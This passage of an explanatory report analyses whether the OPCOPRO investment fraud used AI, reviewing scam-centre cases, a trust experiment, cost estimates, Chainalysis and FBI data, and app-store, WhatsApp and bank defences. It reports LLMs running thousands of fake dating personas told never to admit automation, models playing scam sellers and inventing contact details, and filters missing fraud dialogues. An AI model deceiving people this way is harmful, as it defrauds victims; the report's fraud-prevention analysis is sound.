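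A newcomer to the group saw about half a dozen accounts discussing investment. One posed as an expert, and the others posed as investors with varying confidence and experience. According to OpenAI, the scammers had produced the entire conversation themselves and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

The people running that exchange used an LLM to translate a finished script, so neither they nor the software made up replies as the chat went on. To someone in the group, it would still have looked much like OPCOPRO, because the members would have replied promptly and fluently and the expert would have answered every question. A lively group can therefore come from translated scripts, though this does not show that OPCOPRO worked the same way.

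Another operation described in the same account, also probably Cambodian, combined human scammers with an LLM. The scammers asked ChatGPT to write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and social media messages in their voices. They often pasted in what appeared to be a target's latest message and asked the model to continue the conversation as the persona. Victims of this operation were exchanging messages with an LLM through a person who relayed each one.

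OpenAI also saw scammers ask for text without long dashes, which many readers now associate with chatbots. Such signs become less reliable as scammers learn about them, so a group whose messages lack them may still rely heavily on an LLM.

### People and software working together

In most other cases from 2025 and 2026, people used models for parts of the job. People used the accounts in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Digital Watch's *WhatsApp scams prompt Meta crackdown* describes scammers in Cambodia who used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in English, Spanish and Swahili, then moved people to WhatsApp and Telegram. There is no evidence in either case that software held the later conversations alone.

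OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated scam. A Cambodian network that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Its advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted. On Telegram, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT then both messaged him. Finally, a "mentor" who used ChatGPT to write and translate pressed him to pay for a series of tasks.

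OpenAI calls this mixture of manual prompting and an automatic chatbot unusual. The network still had departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work. Its supervisors spoke Chinese and its workers spoke Indonesian, so it also used ChatGPT for their internal messages. The same publication describes a separate fraud that offered to recover the losses of earlier scam victims. Those scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets.

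In July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another network, probably in or near the Cambodian border city of Poipet, which OpenAI had investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to create fake investment experts, write and translate messages, and make pictures of forged share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. They also used it to advertise "chatter" jobs in Poipet that included flights, meals and accommodation. This network evidently still needed people to chat, although OPCOPRO had supposedly managed without them months earlier.

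Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern among the large criminal groups in South-East Asia. Scammers used AI to write believable multi-turn conversations adapted to local dialect and slang. The same groups also trained staff for specialised roles, and some of the workers were coerced.

### A case in which software did run the personas

Software can play thousands of people at once, though these cases might suggest otherwise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents a Chinese app studio that did this with a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 personas that talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio had told these people that its service was fully human.

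The personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of about 500 per persona, or 36 a day, and at most about 94 per person they talked to. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated and to take users through a fixed series of conversational stages. Its software also tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. There were enough personas to fill more than 50 groups the size of OPCOPRO's.

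Even so, the studio hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, and mixed their profiles with the others. These workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media to convince doubtful users that the people on the app were real. To send a message, they tapped one of three replies suggested by a smaller AI model. A person could answer within seconds this way, which is another reason not to treat speed alone as proof of a bot.

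The studio is only partly comparable to OPCOPRO. It made money when users bought more messages, so its personas only had to keep people talking, while OPCOPRO's had to persuade victims to hand over savings. The studio also controlled its own apps and did not need a WhatsApp account for every persona. But holding friendly daily conversations is much the same task in both. Anthropic had seen a smaller version in 2025, when someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers.

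### What these cases suggest about OPCOPRO

In August 2026, Meta concluded that scammers were using AI at every stage of fraud but had not automated the whole process. They still needed people to set up convincing businesses that could accept payments, move the money without alarming victims, and launder it. Meta had not yet seen criminals use AI agents at scale.

This is evidence that AI didn't run all of OPCOPRO, since somebody had to arrange for bank transfers to reach an account and for the money to leave it. It is much weaker evidence that AI didn't run the chats, because conversation is not among the main obstacles Meta lists.

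Each AI company sees only the scammers who use its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that criminals increasingly use several models together. Fraudsters who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no records with a provider, and people who can automate a whole chat group can probably do this too. The published cases may therefore underrepresent fully automatic systems relative to people pasting text into chatbots. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones.

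OpenAI would rather its product be seen as aiding old scams than as causing new ones, and Meta benefits if people believe its defences are holding. Check Point has the opposite interest, so it helps that the companies' accounts include details, such as the translated script and the job advertisements, that do not depend on their general conclusions.

OPCOPRO most likely used both AI and human workers. The operators almost certainly used an image generator, and an LLM or translation software probably produced much of the Hebrew. The conversations among staged members could have followed scripts written by people or an LLM. People probably handled the money. The main uncertainty is the private chats. Software could have run them alone, but the published evidence fits workers using a chatbot about equally well. The chats may have been "fully synthetic", but Check Point has not shown that they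 were.

### Evidence that would settle it

Seized computers and phones would be the best evidence of how much of the operation AI ran. Investigators should find a program connecting the WhatsApp accounts to an LLM, with instructions for each character, if software ran the personas, or shift rotas, wage records and perhaps scripts if people did. Testimony from a former worker would also help, as interviews with workers from other scam centres have. But nobody has identified the operators, so a seizure doesn't seem close.

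Investigators could also answer much of this question from an AI company's account records. Programs normally send requests to a model through an API, a direct software connection, while workers usually type or paste them into a chat window. A steady stream of victims' messages arriving through an API, each answered within seconds, would suggest that software was handling the conversations, while irregular pasting and frequent requests to rewrite an answer would suggest that people were. No AI company is known to have linked any of its accounts to OPCOPRO.

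Those records might be hard to recognise. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that the instructions looked like ordinary role-play and that no single exchange revealed the deception, so it had to look at the activity as a whole. No provider held the complete record, because the studio had reached Claude through resellers and used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies.

Full message logs with exact times would be easier to obtain, since Check Point or a victim may already have them. Suppose a researcher had messaged 20 staged members at three in the morning and asked each a different odd question. One worker spending 15 seconds on each reply would have needed five minutes. If 20 detailed, relevant answers had arrived within ten seconds, the operators would have needed either a large night shift or software. Check Point does not describe such a test.

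Even without a test, several weeks of logs could show whether replies slowed when one person had many chats open, or stopped at the same mealtimes every day. Regular gaps would be weaker evidence of human operators than a lack of gaps would be of AI, because a bot can be programmed to pause. The logs would also show how often the personas answered something that no script could have anticipated. Check Point has published no timestamped logs, although its main claim about AI depends on the chats. It could still release them with the victims' names removed.

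## Does AI make such fraud more effective or cheaper?

AI could help investment fraudsters persuade more people to pay, or make it cheaper to talk to each one. Lower costs would matter even if chatbots were no more persuasive than people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) found that romance-baiting workers drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because winning someone's trust takes weeks of work. If chatting cost almost nothing, fraudsters could afford to pursue these people too.

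### A week with a person and a chatbot

The same researchers ran the closest thing to a direct test of persuasion. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an LLM, but the volunteers did not know this. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

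Both partners followed week-long plans based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. The LLM's conversations began with light topics such as food and hobbies, and included a feigned illness on the fourth day to win sympathy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the LLM's messages, while GPT-4o summarised earlier chats and took over during outages. Other software made the messages look hand-typed and restarted the conversation when a volunteer went quiet.

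The volunteers then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the LLM more overall (p = 0.007). If the two partners inspired equal trust, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and weaker for reliability, where chance is a more plausible explanation (p = 0.076).

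On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

That second result is less certain than the percentages suggest. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on those who installed one app but not the other, and the published percentages don't show how many did. If all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the LLM's, then six people agreed only to the LLM's and none agreed only to the human's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If two of the four refused the LLM, the split would be eight to two, and the chance would be about 11%.

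The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity app, having claimed two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve it. Some volunteers may have installed the second app because it sounded more useful or because they wanted to do a friend a favour.

The human partners came from the lead author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, are desperate because they are held by force. The trial therefore compared an LLM with trained amateurs, and an experienced scammer might have done better than either.

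Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM. One described its company as "almost addictive", and another called it a very good listener. Gressel and colleagues think the LLM may have done better because it seemed attentive and kept trying to draw people into conversation. That would help a fraudster, because software can give every victim the same attention.

Both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so the volunteers had more reason to trust them than to trust a stranger on WhatsApp. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than transferring savings. These conditions applied to both partners, so they give more reason to doubt the 46% and 18% as predictions of real fraud than to doubt the gap between them.

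When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked it out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the volunteers may have noticed oddities during the week without having any reason to think about them. One woman asked her partner whether he was using AI and believed him when he said no.

The trial shows that an LLM could keep up a friendly relationship for a week and win at least as much trust as an amateur. Newer models were already available when the OPCOPRO messages began, so the operators could have used a better model than the one tested.

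Safety filters might make LLMs less useful to fraudsters if they blocked such chats. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues they had generated with another LLM, and none detected the fraud. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.6% of a separate set of fake tax demands, which contained open threats.

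The researchers applied the filters to one message at a time, and a message asking whether someone has eaten lunch is harmless by itself. AI companies can also examine an account's whole activity, as OpenAI did with the Cambodian networks, so a scammer could still be caught despite the detection rate of zero here.

### From one friend to a crowd

The volunteers spoke to one partner at a time, so the trial is more relevant to OPCOPRO's private chats than to its group of about 90. A group adds social pressure, but the operators also have to keep more personas consistent, and the victim has more chances to notice a mistake.

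In an experiment that comes closer, Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with an LLM that argued for healthier eating. In some chats, a second LLM, called Yuu, played a fellow listener. Yuu started out doubtful and, in one version, was persuaded in the third of five exchanges.

People changed their attitudes more when Yuu was persuaded than when they faced the persuader alone. The change was greatest when they had first made small talk with Yuu. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, people changed their attitudes less, much as a single dissenter had weakened the majority's influence in Asch's experiments.

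These results suggest that the OPCOPRO operators could have made their group more persuasive. A staged member who voiced doubts for a week and then reported a first profit might have swayed a cautious newcomer more than dozens who praised the professor from the start. The small talk with Yuu also resembles the friendly private messages that OPCOPRO victims received. However, Yuu was openly labelled as a dialogue agent, and no participant risked money.

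Later research has studied larger numbers of AI participants. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people resisted wording they thought an AI had produced, but that the pressure to conform grew with the share of AI agents in the group. In OPCOPRO the staged members posed as people, so this resistance would have protected only victims who suspected the members were AI. A review of earlier work in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found mixed evidence that artificial agents create group pressure at all.

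No published trial seems to have placed unsuspecting people in a group of AI-run investors and then asked them for money. An ethics board would probably not approve one that used the participants' own savings.

In 2024, the Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's financial regulator, published *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*. It describes a simulation in which participants put 22% more money into scams enhanced with AI than into conventional ones. The researchers had used widely available AI tools to improve the fraudulent material. This is better evidence about OPCOPRO's websites and publicity than about weeks of conversation. People may also take more risks in a simulation than with their own money.

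### Where the labour goes

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam-centre insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of them trafficked, but 30 held senior or specialist roles such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, and handled management and technology.

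If software took over all the chatting in that division, about 39 people could do the work of 300, an 87% cut in staff. Costs would probably fall by less than that, because senior staff are likely to earn more than the people they supervise.

In a simplified example, private chats take more work than the group chat. Suppose a fraudulent investment club has 90 staged members, who each send five messages a day to the group, and 30 real victims, who each receive 40 private messages a day from various personas. Suppose also that a worker needs one minute to write a message by hand, or 15 seconds to get one from an LLM and paste it in.

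| Task | Messages per day | Written by hand | Pasted from an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged members in the group | 90 × 5 = 450 | 7.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Private chats with victims | 30 × 40 = 1,200 | 20 hours | 5 hours |

One worker could therefore run the whole crowd by hand in a normal working day, while the private chats would need two or three people. Full automation would save 7.5 hours on the crowd and 20 on the private chats. Pasting replies from an LLM would save 15 of those 20 hours, so the operators could have gained most of the benefit without full automation.

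The result depends on all 30 victims sharing one group. In Check Point's account, nearly every member of a group was fake. If each victim had a separate group, the operators would have needed 30 sets of fake members, and writing separate messages for each group would have taken 225 hours a day. But the operators could have posted the same script in every group. Reusing a script would not have worked in the private chats.

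The one-minute figure is also a guess. A worker who has to look up what a victim said last week will need longer, and one with a good script will need less. Changing the figure affects both tasks equally unless private messages take longer to write. That seems likely, and it would make the private chats an even larger share of the work.

### What the software costs

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) simulated a much smaller scam than OPCOPRO, telling ten current LLMs to pose as sellers who offer free garden furniture and ask for the delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment, and running both sides cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

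The 61% success rate is weak evidence about real people, since Squire had instructed every simulated buyer to want the furniture and to be willing to pay a delivery fee. Most of the buyers who wanted evidence of the seller's identity did not pay. But one model invented a phone number in 16 of those conversations, and the buyer paid every time.

The cost figure is easier to apply to other cases. Each conversation cost about 1.5 cents and typically took six messages, or about a quarter of a cent per message. At that rate, the 1,200 private messages in the example would cost $3 a day. Longer chats cost more because the model has to process more of the earlier conversation each time. Even at ten times the price, the messages would cost $30 for 20 hours of work, or $1.50 an hour.

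That is less than paid staff would earn in most countries, but scam centres do not always pay their staff. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than buying access to LLMs for software to use. Some centres also make money from their workers by charging inflated prices for basic amenities, and one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

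All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate, polish and draft messages, usually by copying and pasting. None described a centre that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Their answers fit the labour example, in which giving workers a chatbot produces most of the saving, though the 34 were not a random sample of scammers.

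OPCOPRO's operators may have faced different prices. A small group without access to forced workers would have had more reason to use software than a Myanmar compound with hundreds of captives, but nobody knows which the operators resembled.

Model refusals would have added little to the cost of the fraud. Eight of the ten models in Squire's test played the seller in almost every conversation, without any trick to bypass their safeguards. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually let the buyer pay on delivery, but a fraudster can choose another model.

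Cheaper chat also does not reduce other expenses, such as advertisements, phone numbers and money laundering. If chatting makes up half of a fraud's costs, software that does it for free can only halve the total.

### Do frauds that buy AI earn more?

Payment records offer another way to look for an effect. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, gave a US Senate committee figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, where she leads research on cyber threats. Chainalysis had compared scams that made visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools with scams that had not:

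| Measure | Payments to AI sellers | No visible payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Scam operations with links to AI vendors earned about 4.5 times as much per operation as those without. Chainalysis infers that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes larger scams more persuasive. But large operations may simply buy more tools of every kind, including AI.

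An invented example shows how large a gap this could create. Imagine 100 large scams that earn $5 million each and 900 small ones that earn $500,000 each. AI has no effect on their earnings. Half of the large scams buy it anyway, as do 5% of the small ones, so the buyers are 50 large scams and 45 small ones:

Average for buyers: (50 × $5 million + 45 × $0.5 million) ÷ 95 ≈ $2.87 million

Average for the rest: (50 × $5 million + 855 × $0.5 million) ÷ 905 ≈ $0.75 million

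The buyers earn 3.8 times as much, although AI has not earned any of them an extra dollar.

Chainalysis's other comparisons make this explanation more plausible. By the same kind of measure, scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made tools for imitating real organisations, were 688 times "more effective" in dollar terms than regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Some of the kits probably cost less than $500, according to the company's report as republished by Asia Times, and every scammer would buy one if it really multiplied a scam's income by 688.

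The figures also give little support to the claim about persuasion. The scams linked to AI sellers took in about nine times as much money per day, but they also received nine times as many transfers. Dividing daily revenue by the number of transfers gives about $138 for these scams and $133 for the others, though this is a rough check because it divides a median by an average. More persuasive scams might be expected to extract larger payments, but these figures mainly show a larger number of payments. AI might have persuaded more people to make payments of the usual size, but a bigger advertising budget might have had the same effect.

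Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, so the comparison group must include some AI users, which could also have made the gap too small. The group could easily include a scam centre whose workers had ChatGPT subscriptions paid for by card. The sellers that Chainalysis tracked also offered face-swapping and deepfake software, so the figures do not isolate the effect of LLMs.

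The difference was 22% in the Ontario simulation, where researchers decided which scams used AI. That experiment tested only the persuasive effect of better material, so AI could add more by letting scammers reach more people. Chainalysis could learn more by comparing how a scam's income changed after its first payment to an AI seller with how income changed for similar scams that never made such a payment. It should already have the dates needed for this comparison.

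### The FBI's count

The FBI has begun to count complaints that mention AI. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, about 7% of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to all investment fraud.

The true share could be higher, because victims are unlikely to notice AI that only writes text. Someone deceived by a deepfake video may later learn that the celebrity never made it, but a victim of LLM-written messages sees only ordinary-looking text and will probably report a dishonest adviser and a fake trading app without mentioning AI. The FBI says that scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, so even victims who compared messages might not recognise a common source.

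But the true share could also be lower. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the reported information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even without evidence that the criminals used it. OPCOPRO's leaders advertised an AI trading platform, so a complaint about the scheme could have received the label even if people had typed every message.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. However, the gap would look the same if most of the frauds had used no AI. The FBI may well be right, but the agency would need evidence from the frauds themselves to show this, such as chat logs or seized computers.

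The average loss in investment complaints that mentioned AI was about $145,000, compared with $117,000 in the others. AI may have made the fraud more persuasive. The difference could also arise because people with more to invest are more attracted to supposed AI trading, or because people who lose more write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

If AI mainly made fraud cheaper, criminals would probably pursue more people, including some with less money. The figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud fit this pattern. Complaints rose by 48% from 2024 to 2025 but losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. But greater public awareness could also have led more people with small losses to report them.

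The FBI recorded about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses in 2025 from investment-club scams, the category closest to OPCOPRO. It does not say how many of those complaints mentioned AI. It also did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot yet show whether such mentions are becoming more common.

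## Who could have stopped it?

The OPCOPRO operators relied on companies that had no part in the fraud. Phone networks delivered the text messages, WhatsApp carried the chats, Apple and Google distributed the app, and banks or cryptocurrency exchanges moved the money. Each saw only a piece of the operation. Apple and Google perhaps had the best opportunity to stop it, because they review every app in their stores before the public can install it.

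### What happened to the app

Google removed the Android app independently, according to Check Point, but the iPhone version was still live when the report came out in January 2026. No later report on the iPhone app has turned up, so it is unclear when Apple removed it or whether the operators withdrew it. Check Point does not mention reporting the app to Apple, although it published a link to the listing.

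Removing an app from a store prevents new installations, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working. Someone who had installed OPCOPRO in November could probably still have opened it in January and seen a healthy balance, if its servers were still running. Neither company is known to have warned people who had installed it.

### The stores' rules

Apple tells developers in its *App Review Guidelines* that an app should offer more than "a repackaged website". OPCOPRO's WebView app seems to have broken this rule. But a reviewer has to judge whether an app is useful and "app-like" enough, and one who saw charts, an account page and a trading menu may have decided that OPCOPRO's was.

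Google has a narrower rule on such apps. Its *Spam* policy forbids those whose main purpose is to display a website without the owner's permission. The OPCOPRO operators controlled the pages in their app, so they didn't need anyone else's permission.

Both companies also restrict who may offer financial apps. Apple says trading and investment apps should come from the institution that provides the service, and it requires licences wherever the app is available. It also says a legal entity, not an individual developer, should submit apps that need sensitive personal information. Google requires developers of share-trading, investment and cryptocurrency exchange apps to register as organisations.

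Google lists the licences it accepts for cryptocurrency exchanges in each country. In Israel, the developer needs a licence from the capital markets authority or the central bank. In the United States, it needs either a bank charter or both an MSB registration and a state money transmitter registration. The MSB registration that OPCOPRO's leaders mentioned in the chat would not have been enough alone in either country.

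It is uncertain whether Google applied this list to OPCOPRO. Developers declare which financial features their app has, and an app that supposedly traded shares with AI might not have counted as a cryptocurrency exchange. Google's *Financial Services* policy requires every financial app to follow local law and bans deceptive products, but its detailed requirements for licence documents apply to personal loans. Check Point does not discuss what the developers told either store.

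A licence check can also fail if the fraudsters submit somebody else's details. *App store scams*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes two fraudulent apps published in Apple's store under the name of a real company, All Amplified Media. The listings gave the home address of the company's director, Ali Sezgin. Sezgin says that when he complained, Apple treated the matter as a dispute between two companies and told him to contact the fraudsters. Apple removed the apps after Which? got in touch.

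An app store could prevent much of this by calling a company on the number in an official register before publishing an app in its name. If Apple had called Sezgin, he could have said that the apps were not his.

### Why a reviewer may see something harmless

Apple asks developers of apps with a login to supply a demonstration account and to keep their servers running during the review. The reviewer signs in and sees whatever the server sends at that moment. The developer of a WebView app can change the app's pages after approval without submitting an update for review.

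Security researchers had described how fraudulent investment apps got into official app stores long before OPCOPRO. Sophos' *Fraudulent CryptoRom Trading Apps Sneak into Apple and Google App Stores* (2023) identified Ace Pro and MBM_BitScan as the first CryptoRom apps to get past Apple's review. CryptoRom is Sophos' name for scams that use romance to lure victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. Until then, the fraudsters had needed awkward workarounds to get their apps onto iPhones.

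Sophos found seven more apps in the two stores that August. One, BerryX, had a description about reading but opened to a fake trading screen. The developers had submitted ordinary web content for review and changed the server after approval. Many of the apps shared templates and descriptions, so Sophos suspected that one or two groups had made all seven.

The fake trading apps that Group-IB found in 2024 followed the same pattern. According to Monsanto, one claimed to calculate algebraic formulas and the volumes of 3D shapes, and another offered news about shares. A Group-IB analyst explains in Security Boulevard's *Fake Trading Apps for Android, iOS Lead to Pig Butchering Scam* (2024) that the app's "primary function is to open a Web View activity". Removing the apps from the stores made the fraud harder to run but did not end it, because the criminals then distributed them through phishing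 websites.

The OPCOPRO operators may not have needed to change the app's pages after approval. The app carried the brand's own name, and a fake trading screen looks much like a real one. If the reviewer saw the same screen as the victims and believed it, a second review a month later would not have helped, but asking for an investment licence might have. If the operators did change the pages after approval, a second review could have caught them unless the server recognised the reviewer. Check Point does not say which happened.

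### The fake Ledger wallet

In April 2026, three months after Check Point's report, a fake cryptocurrency app in Apple's Mac App Store cost its users about $9.5 million. It imitated Ledger Live, the software for a popular cryptocurrency wallet. MacRumors' *Apple Removes Fake Crypto Wallet App That Stole $9.5 Million* (2026) notes that the wallet's maker offers its real Mac app only on its own website.

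The fake app asked for the user's recovery phrase, a list of 24 words that gives complete control of a wallet. More than 50 people lost money between 7 and 13 April. Three of them lost $3.23 million, $2.08 million and $1.95 million, together about three-quarters of the total.

9to5Mac's *Apple pulls fake Ledger app and Freecash in rough day* reports that nobody had explained how the app passed review or why Apple did not act when the first reports of theft appeared. Apple told the site that it had "zero tolerance" for fraudulent apps. It said it had removed the app and closed the developer's account, and that users could report scams through its website.

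AppleInsider's *Bogus crypto wallet on App Store* gives the app's listed publisher as "Leva Heal", which has no connection with Ledger. A reviewer who compared the two names would have had good reason to stop the app. OPCOPRO was harder to catch this way because the brand was invented, so there was no genuine owner to compare the publisher with.

Closing one account may not keep a developer out of Apple's store for long. 9to5Mac cites earlier investigations in which other news organisations found scam apps that had disappeared from the store and come back under different accounts.

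### Should the stores do more?

Apple and Google can point out that they already stop many bad apps. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company examined more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, rejected over two million, and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. That year, Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. It says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and keeps checking apps after publication.

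These totals don't show how many frauds got through. Apple rejects apps for many reasons, including poor quality and privacy violations. It accepted roughly 7.1 million submissions in 2025, so if one in 10,000 of those had been fraudulent, it would have let through about 710. The $2.2 billion in Apple's headline comes from the company's work against payment fraud, such as purchases with stolen cards, while OPCOPRO's victims paid into a fake investment by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

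In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something ordinary, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit financial fraud. The year before, it had removed or rejected just over 17,000 apps for bait-and-switch violations, according to figures it gave 9to5Mac. Apple may have become better at finding such apps, or developers may have submitted more of them. Apple does not say how long the apps stayed in the store or how much money people lost.

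MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) noted that deceptive apps still sometimes get past Apple. They also get past Google. *Google Play Early Access Abused by Thousands of Suspicious Android Apps* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found thousands of deceptive apps in the part of Google's store for unfinished apps. Some imitated known brands or used deepfake advertisements.

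Stricter checks would make honest developers wait longer, and small firms would find the paperwork harder than large ones. But an app store could limit the strictest checks to apps that accept deposits for investment, which are probably a small share of all submissions. It could ask for a licence number, look it up and call the licensed firm. This seems reasonable to expect of Apple, which tells the public that experts review every app and so encourages the trust that OPCOPRO's operators exploited.

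The law is moving toward holding app stores responsible for fraudulent content. Which? says that Britain's Online Safety Act will require them to prevent and remove it, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover. In September 2025, the European Commission used the EU's Digital Services Act to ask Apple and Google how they dealt with financial scams, including fake financial apps.

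### Text messages and WhatsApp

Before any app was involved, the phone marked the OPCOPRO text as possible spam, but some people followed the link anyway. Phone networks can also block or label texts sent under unregistered names. Singapore has required organisations to register their sender names since 2023, and texts from unregistered senders arrive under the label "Likely-SCAM". People can still ignore this label, as OPCOPRO's victims ignored the spam warning.

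WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it cannot read them in transit, but it can still see when accounts registered, which groups they join and how often other users report them. A group of 90 in which nearly every member uses a new account with an internet calling number should look odd, though Check Point does not say how old the accounts were.

When someone reports a chat, WhatsApp receives its most recent messages and can review them. Any member of an ordinary group might report a fraud, but the staged members of an OPCOPRO group had no reason to. A report could come only from the victim, who for weeks thought the group was genuine.

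Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said in August 2025 that it had removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year. It also introduced a warning screen that appears when a stranger adds someone to an unfamiliar group. The screen describes the group and lets the person leave without opening the chat. The first OPCOPRO texts went out two months later, but people who tapped the link in a text joined the group themselves, so they may never have seen the warning.

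The makers of any LLM behind the chats might also have noticed something, but probably only by examining the whole account.

### Press-release distributors

Distributors had the text of the OPCOPRO announcements before publication. The most obvious check was to ask Goldman Sachs or Oppenheimer whether it had agreed to a partnership. Even someone with no knowledge of finance could have asked why the company's name kept changing or why the announcements placed Denver in China.

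The disclaimers on the press releases could help only readers who noticed them, and the group leaders could send members a screenshot of the headline without the disclaimer. Distributors could instead refuse to publish any announcement of an investment product unless the company proves it is licensed, and they could confirm partnerships with both partners.

This would have kept the operators' claims off a real newspaper's web address, but it would not have stopped the fraud on its own. The operators could publish whatever they liked on their five websites, and they had already spent weeks winning members' trust in the chat.

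### Banks and exchanges

A bank sees the payment but usually not the conversation that led to it. It may notice that a customer who has never invested is sending a large sum to a new recipient, or that the recipient's account receives money from many strangers and empties within hours. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. A delay gives the bank time to ask questions and the customer time to talk to somebody outside the group.

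Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the receiving bank also has a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that contributed to the loss.

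These rules cover only transfers between accounts in Britain, and only if somebody else controls the receiving account. OPCOPRO accepted both bank transfers and cryptocurrency. A British victim who sent £20,000 to a stranger's British bank account should get back at least £19,900. A victim who moved the same amount to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, bought USDT and sent the coins to the fraudsters would get nothing under these rules, because her bank transfer went to her own account and the rules do not cover cryptocurrency.

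Other countries place more of the duty on phone companies and online platforms:

- Australia passed a law in February 2025 that requires the industries it covers to take reasonable steps against scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government planned to start with banks, phone companies and some online platforms, including messaging services. App stores were not in the first group.
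- In Singapore, banks and phone companies share the cost of some phishing losses when they fail in set duties. The scheme leaves out people who knowingly send money to a fake investment. But since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe he is being scammed.
- EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that online platforms should repay banks for some fraud losses if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and left it up. The promised refunds are mainly for customers deceived by someone posing as their own bank. An OPCOPRO victim would probably have had to show that the bank's fraud controls were inadequate.

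Singapore's police power is the best fit for a fraud like OPCOPRO. After weeks in the group, a victim may trust "Professor James" more than a bank employee he has never met, and may insist on paying despite every warning. The power is intrusive because it lets the police stop an adult from spending his own money. They are supposed to use it only after persuasion fails. These measures would have done little for someone paying from an Israeli bank account, because each applies only to firms in its own market.

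Cryptocurrency exchanges can check the address a customer wants to pay against lists of addresses used in known frauds. This works only after somebody has reported the address, so it protects later victims better than the first ones. The companies that issue USDC and USDT can freeze coins at an address, usually at the request of the police or a court. Fraudsters often move money on within hours, but the companies could have frozen whatever remained in the three wallets Check Point listed. Nobody has reported that they did.

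### Checks a person can make

These checks take no special skill, and each can fail. They appear in the order an OPCOPRO victim could have used them.

| When | What to check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
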